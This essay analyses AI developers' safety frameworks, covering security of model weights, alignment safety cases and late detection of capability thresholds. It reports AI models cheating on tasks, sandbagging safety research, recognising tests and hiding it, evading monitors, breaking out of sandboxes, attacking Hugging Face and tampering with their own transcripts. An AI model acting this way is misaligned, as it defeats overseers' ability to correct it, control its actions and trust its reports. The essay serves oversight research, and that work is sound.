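The standard requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware. Current commercial chips fall short of this. Manufacturers must build in the protection before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, and the features take years to develop. A customer who asks after tapeout has to wait for a later generation of chips. A company may be able to get around part of this problem by restricting its chips to a small set of programs that it has checked cannot leak data. This needs no help from the manufacturer but makes the software harder to build.

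Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Private companies can't investigate their employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough. If it isn't, the company may need new legal authority, and it can't control when that comes. In *Security*, a talk she gave while co-leading the Task Force, Thiergart (2025) called the American government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign engineers it can't replace.

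**Suppliers and data.** RAND's SL5 allows a company to use only hardware and software that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart said in her talk that there was no time to bring the supply chain back to the United States, so other controls would have to compensate. SL5 also requires companies to screen all incoming data for material planted to corrupt a model. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker, so starting early would not guarantee success.

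These measures protect the weights much better than the ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some methods for improving AI systems can pass to an outsider in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A bandwidth limit does nothing to prevent that. If automated research produces a stream of valuable methods, a company might keep its weights safe and still lose much of its lead.

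### How many years?

RAND's 2024 report says some of the efforts needed to reach SL5 "may require years to implement", but it doesn't estimate the total time. It describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and says reaching it will probably take help from the national security community.

The five-year figure sometimes given for SL5 is a second-hand upper estimate for part of the work, and it comes from Ladish's February 2024 talk. He said that RAND's ten-page interim report suggested some of the research and development might take as long as five years. He added that he didn't know enough to judge this and would love it to be wrong. An automatic summary posted under the talk turned this into a claim that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

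In May 2025 the Task Force's Thiergart said the aim was to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years, though she thought they would need it in one to two. She judged the effort "about three years late". The Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 aims for 2028 or 2029 and warns that this "requires starting now", which implies roughly two to four years from the draft. These targets show what people working hard on the problem consider achievable, and a company making less effort would probably take longer.

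The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, wrote in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path SL5 will probably not exist before AI companies reach their thresholds for automated AI research. This is very nearly the critics' argument, and it comes from people who are trying to build the safeguard.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, reached a similar view in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wrote that if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be "years away" from managing it. He proposed a government-led programme lasting two to three years.

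These estimates are not independent, because Nevo wrote both the RAND report and the later proposal, and the Task Force took its security levels from RAND. Others have repeated the point without adding an estimate. For example, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) says that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. No AI company has yet built an SL5 facility and reported how long it took. The individual steps are better evidence than the totals, because anyone can check that chips have design cycles and buildings take time to construct.

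Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures could stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, companies need much less lead time than the critics believe. If the second is, even a company that starts ten years early couldn't keep such a model from a determined state, and the only protection is not to build it.

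### The workshop and its two-year claim

Clymer and colleagues make the broadest claim about lead times, in a paper they published in April 2025 after a two-day workshop. The workshop's 20 participants came from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several countries, including China. The group settled on two thresholds and two recommendations for each.

A company reaches the first threshold when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. By then it should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even where AI does the work. It should also be able to detect agents that use its computers for serious unauthorised purposes, such as a secret training run.

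The second threshold comes when AI agents could quickly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions. By then, the company should promptly tell its home government about any catastrophic risks that AI-accelerated research has created. It should also be secure enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from taking its critical software. The group thought this threshold might come later than the first, or never.

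Clymer and colleagues urge developers to start now because "most safety practices require over two years of preparation", but they give no source or calculation for this claim. Later in the paper, they cite RAND for the narrower point that security against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. That doesn't cover their other recommendations or supply the two-year figure, so the claim is best read as the judgement of informed people.

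The argument is more plausible for some of the recommendations than for others. Within weeks, a company could arrange to warn its government about a new risk. The recommendations also include government testing of models that companies use only internally, and perhaps new powers for governments to intervene quickly. Legislation of that kind could easily take two years. The lead time for understanding automated research is harder to guess because it depends on how well people can check AI systems' work.

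The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Under its scheme, safeguards must be ready by the time the threshold arrives, so the company has to start work years earlier, based on a forecast. Like the critics of the companies' frameworks, the paper objects to waiting for the capability before starting work.

### What the companies have planned

In 2025 Stein-Perlman compared the companies' frameworks with what he thought the danger required, and concluded that the companies were planning only for SL3 to SL4, even for very powerful models. He thought OpenAI's High controls sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Anthropic had promised protection against states at its upper threshold, but he didn't find the promise credible without a plan, especially since Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027.

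Stein-Perlman thought the companies should have SL5 by the time AI helps them as much as making every employee ten times faster would. He estimated that overall progress would then be about three times as fast, because research also depends on computing power. He did not think the companies needed such strong security yet, but he worried that they couldn't adopt it quickly once they did, because getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. So he wanted them to prepare in advance so that they would have the option. He is not a security engineer, and he says his views on costs and timing are impressions from conversations with people who are.

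Anthropic's experience with a lower standard supports his doubts. Shortly before its ASL-3 security standard took effect in May 2025, the company narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic couldn't meet the earlier version in time. That is a guess about motive, and a company might reasonably decide to require protection against its most trusted engineers only at a higher security level.

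The change matters whatever the reason for it, because an outside hacker who takes over an employee's account or computer gains whatever access that employee has, and Stein-Perlman thinks the exception probably covers many employees. RAND treats attackers who pose as insiders as a central problem at SL3, well below the level needed against states. If Stein-Perlman is right about the motive, the company met its deadline by narrowing the safeguard. A company could do the same with security against states, which is much harder to achieve.

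A framework's thresholds can also do some good long before they are reached, by prompting companies to start security work earlier. Painter said he had seen companies put more staff and attention into security after writing a framework, because their leaders realised that a missing safeguard might one day delay the next model.

### Where state-level security stands in 2026

None of the three companies appears to have claimed publicly that it could protect its weights from a top-priority state operation. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed protection against states from the company's own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's recommendations stop at SL4, so even if the company follows them, it will be one level short of SL5 when AI can do the whole job of AI R&D. OpenAI still hasn't specified its Critical standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it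 has started on the parts that take years.

Estimates of how secure the companies are remain informed guesses. In February 2024 Ladish put most AI companies between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most of the frontier companies were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3 now. If these guesses are right, the industry has gained perhaps half a level in about two years. RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, so progress through the remaining two levels will probably be slower unless something changes.

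The companies show signs of taking the problem seriously. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and Google DeepMind's former chief all contributed to the Task Force's standard, though contributors don't necessarily endorse it. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the Task Force is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies. These are far from working data centres, but they could reveal problems before a company spends billions on a real one.

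### Could AI do the work faster?

If AI can speed up AI research, it can presumably speed up security too. Stein-Perlman agrees that this is true for some security work, and expects AI to help a great deal before SL5 becomes necessary. A capable model could search old code for weaknesses or rewrite programs to make them safer, and an AI company has an enormous amount of code to go through.

The slowest job determines when a model is secure. Suppose a company needs two years to clean up its software and three years to get suitable chips and buildings, and does both at once. If AI cuts the software work to six months, the company still waits three years. Stein-Perlman therefore advises companies to begin with the jobs that AI won't speed up much, along with any that prepare for automated work later. A company that follows this advice can reasonably leave much of the programming until its models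 are better, but putting everything off would also delay the slow work that AI can't shorten much.

Attackers will have AI as well. Nevo expects them to adopt new tools faster than defenders, because a defender has to test a change, get approval and install it across critical systems, while an attacker can try a new tool straight away. Letting a model build its own restraints also carries some risk. Clymer and colleagues want security measures that hold up even if AI systems try to sabotage them, so people would have to check the model's security work with particular care.

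### The cost to a company that goes first

Strong security slows research. The Task Force's standard forbids interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, where all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Researchers who are used to trying an idea within minutes would have to wait longer there, though the standard allows freer experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that most frontier engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. She also listed as an open question whether a company could keep running its models at all under SL5.

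Securing a model against a state would be expensive. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said his estimate wasn't well calibrated. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure facilities for the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. Painter reported a conversation about a 30-person firm that might have to stop its research and put everyone on security to reach even a weaker level of protection.

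A company that bears these costs alone falls behind its competitors, and Stein-Perlman thinks this is why no company plans to bear them. He wants each company to state what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, admit when it falls short, and call for all of them to improve together. Nevo adds that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its models, so it will tend to spend too little on security even without competition. Both conclude that companies acting separately won't secure their models well enough, and Nevo wants the government to pay for much of the work.

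Preparing to adopt SL5 is much less burdensome than working under it. Researchers can carry on as before while builders put up the shielded rooms and chip makers add the missing features, and Nevo argues that this preparation doesn't slow AI progress. He suggests starting with small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also house a model that a company discovers, after training, is too dangerous to leave where it is. IAPS proposes a similar pilot to find out what such security costs.

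Even a company that already has the option to switch needs time to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology aims for three to six months, and the 2026 standard gives six. A company that waits until it has the model could therefore leave the weights exposed for half a year. To avoid this, it would have to begin the switch about six months before it expected to have such a model, and accept slower research from then on while its competitors continued at full speed.

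## Could developers show that a model is aligned by the time a threshold fires?

Nobody knows how to show in full that a model is aligned, whereas a company that wants to protect its weights from a state knows roughly what to build. Developers can watch how a model behaves, but they can't yet establish what it is trying to do by examining its internal workings. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) compares this with the study of people, since neuroscience can't yet rule out deception either.

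Full assurance therefore requires solving an open research problem, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Developers can plan around the schedules for chips and buildings, but this research might succeed next year, take twenty years, or show that no test of the kind people want is possible. Because the remaining lead time in the timing condition is unknown, a company can't be sure of meeting the condition however early it sets the threshold.

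Not every model needs full assurance, though. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment may be hard partly because people will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves, and partly because models may generalise from their training in misaligned ways. It argues that the first problem hasn't really arrived yet, because people can still understand current models by reviewing their work directly, and help from other models is useful mainly because there is so much to read. That makes it easier to build a decent case that a current model is aligned, but reviewing its work doesn't rule out misaligned generalisation. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may need a much stronger case.

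### What an affirmative case has to establish

Anthropic's 2025 policy required an affirmative case once a model crossed AI R&D-4. To make that case, a developer could argue that the company's safeguards would keep the model from doing much damage even if it had harmful goals, or that the model has no such goals. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve. The second depends on tests, and good test results count for little if the model could have faked them. So the developer also has to show that the model couldn't have hidden harmful goals from the testers.

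Showing that a model is aligned gets harder when the evidence depends partly on work done by AI systems. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Claude models to score behavioural tests, monitor employees' use of its coding tool, review changes to its code, and check whether any training tasks might reward seeking power. If those models cooperated with the one under test, or made mistakes, the case for alignment could look sound when it wasn't.

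Anthropic thought such cooperation was unlikely. It mostly used an older model, Opus 4.5, as the judge, and its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the scoring in the most important settings. However, they read only a few transcripts from one of the main sabotage tests. People also had to approve code before it entered the company's shared codebases, but much research code never went through that process.

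Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents tampered with this kind of work, covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. A wrong label could make a badly behaved model look safe or cause its successor to be trained incorrectly. The scenarios were high-stakes and built to reveal such failures, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

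Honest mistakes may be the more common problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models' outputs on very hard tasks are often extremely misleading. It also reports that models get important things wrong, apparently because another model's output misled them. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may not be trustworthy. The author's claims come mostly from his experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models that served as judge and subject in Anthropic's case.

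### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but it was finding that judgement increasingly hard to make with confidence. It therefore wrote the sabotage report, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was an attempt to have the safeguard ready before the threshold required it, which is what critics ask for.

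Sabotage here means that a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rests its case on four claims:

1. Its training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Its tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
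4. Opus 4.6 is too limited at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do much harm under the company's safeguards.

For the first claim, Anthropic cites wide use of earlier Claude models without signs of such goals. Its researchers had also found it hard to create a subtly misaligned model on purpose. For the second claim, Anthropic draws on simulated scenarios, real use inside and outside the company, and several person-weeks spent studying the model's internal workings.

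The evidence for the third claim is more mixed. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when its reasoning was monitored. Anthropic infers that a model with real hidden goals and similar skill would almost certainly get caught, but says the test isn't strong evidence.

Anthropic tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor caught 7 of 10. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, which could be mistaken for a lack of ability. The sample was small, the models were older, and Anthropic has since improved its methods. But once models do safety research, deliberately poor work that looks like honest failure is one of the harder dangers to rule out.

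Anthropic then goes through eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including flaws in safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data, and a model that copies itself out of the company. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and could question its staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals. The main problem was that a model may recognise a test and behave differently (evaluation awareness). METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, which matters because much of Anthropic's case depends on the model's weaknesses.

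The reviewers already knew of misbehaviour that made them doubt the tests. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the rate of Opus 4.5, though METR cautions that the comparison wasn't rigorous. None of the examples came close to a plan to cause a catastrophe, but METR worried that similar or worse behaviour might have gone undetected.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is reasonable, but it comes too late for an AI R&D threshold, because Anthropic's staff get a new model before the public does and the company can't use later public experience to justify that internal use. If a company never releases a model, it won't get this evidence at all.

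### A case that expires when the threshold fires

Anthropic lists circumstances that would put its case in doubt unless it investigated further. One would expect several of these around an AI R&D threshold.

| What the case assumes | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | A critical function in which models do nearly all the important work and no expert routinely reviews it closely |
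| The alignment tests still work on the model | An improvement in reasoning worth at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| People can read most of the model's reasoning | A competitive model that does dramatically more of its reasoning outside readable text |
| The model is poor at hidden sabotage | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena |
| Staff can see what the model does | A risky use in which fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour |

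A company whose model can replace researchers has a strong reason to let it work with fewer of them, which weakens the first assumption. Such a model is also likely to be well over three months ahead of Opus 4.6. Anthropic writes that the feared impact would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. The case for Opus 4.6 therefore holds largely because that model is below the threshold.

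Faster progress would also make each case go out of date sooner. At twice the early-2025 pace, three months' worth of progress takes about six weeks. At five times that pace, it takes about 18 days. METR began its official review on February 11 and published the result 29 days later, on March 12. At five times the early-2025 pace, a reviewer who took that long would still be working on one model when its successor arrived, and the case might not cover the successor. Anthropic could repeat some tests quickly, but testing a model that recognises tests requires better ones, which take longer.

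### How the assessments changed during 2026

Anthropic's ratings have become less reassuring as its models have improved. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for future obligations under the policy. The February report reached almost the same conclusion.

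In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The company still called the risk very low, but said it was higher than for earlier models and that work on mitigations would have to speed up to keep risks low. It also saw an achievable way to significantly improve on the problems it had already found. The call for faster mitigation work is as close as any developer has come to saying that alignment work could fall behind capabilities.

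The new model also made the tests harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools for reading models' internal workings suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. It is partly encouraging that the tools revealed this suspicion, but someone reading only the transcripts would have missed it.

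The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor a later model, Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. This is probably the most relevant good news for an AI R&D threshold, and it doesn't come from the models' developer. But the institute also found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked, so the models might have behaved well because they recognised the test.

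In an analysis, Redwood Research accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, but based this substantially on prior expectations. It thought Anthropic's experiments provided fairly weak evidence that the model couldn't evade monitoring, and warned that the gaps in the argument might invalidate future assessments. METR took a similar position in February. Both groups think the models are probably safe enough, but they don't think the developer has shown it.

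The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's argument alone supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The assessment included Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use and which is somewhat more capable than any Claude model on sale. Weeks of public use reassured METR about Opus 4.6, but that evidence won't be available for Model 2.

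Much of the August case depends on the claim that the models lack strong covert abilities. Anthropic concedes that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might be able to defeat. The trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review but had not.

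Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one set of evaluations, Claude models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when it reviewed its records after learning of similar trouble at OpenAI, even though one would expect a company to watch its models most closely during testing.

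Google DeepMind's assurances have drawn similar criticism. The company concluded that its Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm through loss of control, but in November Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued on the Redwood Research blog that its safety reports don't demonstrate this.

### Two warnings from OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. These would come earlier than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, which was published after the model's release. An earlier case is better because a model can already act on a company's computers during training, but it is also harder to make. Before training starts, there is no finished model to test, so the case has to rest on earlier models, the training plan and the strength of the containment. The proposal also doesn't establish that anyone can write a convincing case for a model that automates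 research.

OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, usually with the help of other models, to look for bad intentions. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe more broadly that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. The paper's 22 authors include staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

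Anthropic's case also relies heavily on readable reasoning, so this matters beyond OpenAI. In February, Anthropic wrote that its training didn't directly encourage models to make their reasoning look any particular way. In August, according to Mowshowitz, it disclosed that training had exposed models' reasoning to quite a lot of grading pressure. This may not have affected Opus 4.6, but grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes a clean transcript weaker evidence of alignment.

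The Hugging Face incident tested other assumptions. In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents doing cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be isolated from one another. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorisation. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

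Given that motive, the incident is poor evidence of a long-range plan against people, but much better evidence about monitoring. In its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had argued that if information that made models misbehave spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it, and Anthropic could probably stop the spread in time. In the OpenAI incident, the attack ran from July 11 to 13. According to its incident report, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

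OpenAI's safeguards differed from Anthropic's, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's argument. But METR had already warned in its February review that the claim that a company would catch a large spread should be separated from the claim that an uncaught one wouldn't be catastrophic. In July, OpenAI failed to catch a large spread, though it wasn't catastrophic. The second claim becomes less dependable as models become more capable. OpenAI paused some of its training only after the agents had acted.

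Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's August case on misalignment covers intentional harm but not sloppy work or honest mistakes. He thinks most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, including some corruption of the company's own training process. A developer could therefore be right that its model is not trying to sabotage research, and the model's mistakes could still damage that research.

### Could automated researchers do the missing work?

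The main reply is that AI can help solve the problem it creates. If alignment assurance is late because the research is unfinished, a company that suddenly has far more researchers might finish it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's. One per cent of a million is 10,000, and frontier companies now employ thousands of people, so even a small share of that workforce would transform a field as small as alignment.

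There is some evidence that AI systems can help with safety research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, produced better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which its automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. For failures like these, the lead time may already be shrinking and could shrink much further before any model meets an AI R&D threshold.

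But a target is a failure that someone has already identified, so researchers can measure whether a proposed fix makes it less common. An affirmative case also has to address failures that nobody has found, which researchers can't measure this way. Fixing known failures improves a model but doesn't show that no others remain.

Success on a measured target also shows little if the measure is flawed. The forum user joanv, commenting on an earlier Anthropic post about automated alignment researchers, argued that treating alignment as a matter of raising a score requires watertight evaluations, and doubted that the ones in question were robust. An automated researcher may find a way to raise the score without solving the underlying problem. joanv allowed that building watertight evaluations may be easier than solving alignment directly, in which case automated researchers could still do useful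 work.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the most direct argument against relying on this help, and the argument applies even if the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming. Alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One might be deciding how far a test result applies to a stronger model. AI systems could make errors on such tasks that people don't detect, and even correct results could be combined into an overconfident conclusion. The company would then release a misaligned model with a persuasive safety assessment. That is arguably worse than no assessment, because a company that knows it lacks one might wait.

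The problem is harder if the models do have goals of their own. In the first of Anthropic's eight routes, a model quietly does poor work on safety research, for example by writing buggy code, proposing unpromising ideas or taking too long. Anthropic considers its monitoring only a weak defence against this and relies mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 is not inclined to do it. An AI company would therefore be relying on a model's alignment for the research that is supposed to establish alignment.

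Anthropic thought that selective underperformance by a model was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all its critical research. It offered this rough estimate as reassurance, but a fourfold delay would turn a six-month project into a two-year one. Anthropic also expects human participation to provide less protection as it develops more automated safety researchers.

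A company can reduce the circularity by using older models, which it has more reason to trust, to check the work of newer ones. Anthropic did this when it had Opus 4.5 judge Opus 4.6. METR recommends using several models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements, so that one model's blind spot or misalignment matters less. These precautions are sensible, but an older model may not understand what a much more capable one has done, and models built by similar methods may share faults.

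Even if AI helps honestly with alignment research, it may speed up capabilities research more. Companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic thinks this training probably carries over somewhat to experimental safety research, but as of February it didn't train models directly for performance on safety tasks. If AI does speed up capabilities more, they will advance further before the alignment work is finished than if AI had sped up neither.

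Models can also help most with alignment research when the company has the least time to wait for that help. Models below the threshold are safer to use but do less of the research, and the alignment of a model that could do most of it is still in question. A company could set such a model to work on alignment and keep it away from building successors until people had checked the results. But if that work also speeds up AI progress elsewhere in the industry, or if rivals go ahead with similar models, the company gives up more by waiting. At five times the ordinary pace, it gives up five months' worth of ordinary progress for each month that people spend reading the results.

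## Would anyone notice in time that a threshold had been crossed?

A developer can cross an AI R&D threshold without knowing it. Its tests may be too easy to tell a very capable model from a good one, and it may take months to distinguish a real speed-up in progress from a lucky run. Staff may also work with a model for weeks before anyone finishes evaluating it. Once the evidence is available, the company's own leaders decide what it means. All of this lengthens the time between a crossing and its detection, which matters most for safeguards that a company doesn't apply until it declares a crossing.

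### Why tests give late warnings

As Collman and colleagues warned, a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the consequences mathematically. It places dangerous abilities on a single scale and assumes that the tests for each part of the scale have a certain sensitivity. In this setup, evaluators judge an AI system by the most dangerous ability they have detected in it.

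When a system has only just passed a threshold, almost no test can reveal it. Passing a test below the threshold proves nothing about the crossing, and the system fails every test above its own level. Only the tests in between can help, so

chance of having noticed the crossing = 1 − e^(−S)

where S is the combined sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. At the moment of crossing S is zero, and so is the chance of noticing. It rises as systems move further past the threshold, quickly if there are many good tests just above it and slowly if there are few.

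In their example the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems advance by one level per period. With sensitive tests, evaluators notice the crossing half a period late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they notice it about one and a half periods late. Sometimes they never notice, even by the time systems reach the top of the scale:

| Where good tests run out | Chance of a miss, sensitive tests | Chance of a miss, weaker tests |
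|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Almost nil | Just under 10% |
| Soon after the threshold | About 10% | 40% |
| Before the threshold | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues expect real sensitivities to be hard to estimate. But the last row shows why a high threshold is risky. If a company sets its threshold beyond the range of its good tests, it will probably miss the crossing, however good those tests are at lower levels. Average lags can hide this. When the weaker tests run out soon after the threshold, the average lag falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, only because evaluators now miss many crossings they would otherwise have found late.

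The lag in this model is an amount of AI progress, so if progress doubled its pace and the tests stayed as good, evaluators would notice a crossing in half the calendar time. The earlier worked example used a fixed lag of half a year, which is more realistic when the delay comes from surveys, reviews and meetings. Bova and colleagues also expect fast progress to leave less time for building hard tests, so acceleration could increase the lag even when it is measured in AI progress.

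The obvious remedy is to have tests give warning before a model reaches the threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, they should do so while the model still had a sixfold increase in effective compute to go. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic later estimated, that buffer gives about six months' warning, or about three if the same growth takes half as long.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were growing fairly smoothly with scale.

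It also lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Careful tests twice a year may well be better than hasty ones four times a year. But if AI progress ran at five times the ordinary pace, two and a half years' worth could occur between evaluations, unless a notably stronger model prompted an earlier one.

### How Anthropic decided about Claude Opus 4.6

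By February 2026, Anthropic had almost run out of useful tests for AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold. It had designed the tests to identify models that clearly couldn't do the job, so a model that passed needed a closer look. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model passed most of them. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Best result | Level to beat | Expert work needed to reach that level |
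|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel (low-level code for heavy computation) | 427 times faster | 300 times | About 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 65.8% of the complex tests | 90% | About 40 hours |
| Do scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | 0.612 | 0.6 | No estimate |

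The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the research projects, so that test had stopped ruling anything out one model earlier.

The 427-fold result depended on an experimental scaffold (a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the same model's result was 190-fold. A model may therefore have an ability for some time before anyone builds the software that brings it out, and that time is part of the detection lag.

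Time-horizon measurements have hit a similar limit. METR said in May 2026 that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find a 50% horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails about half the time, and enough of them that a few odd results don't skew the estimate. Sixteen hours is two working days, and even junior researchers have projects that take weeks.

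Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Staff were asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

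Anthropic had good reason to ask, because several of the five had given answers that were hard to reconcile, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it followed up only with people whose answers pointed towards a crossing, and nobody seems to have asked the other eleven whether they had underestimated the model.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded a unanimous no. The form also stated that it would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell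 short. It wrote that a more accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the fields that matter most. It based this largely on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model could do so. Anthropic's remaining evidence supported the same conclusion. Staff said the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. It had also failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level person would have found straightforward.

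Anthropic was therefore probably right that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it couldn't tell how far below. It described its position as "a gray zone" and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also said the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

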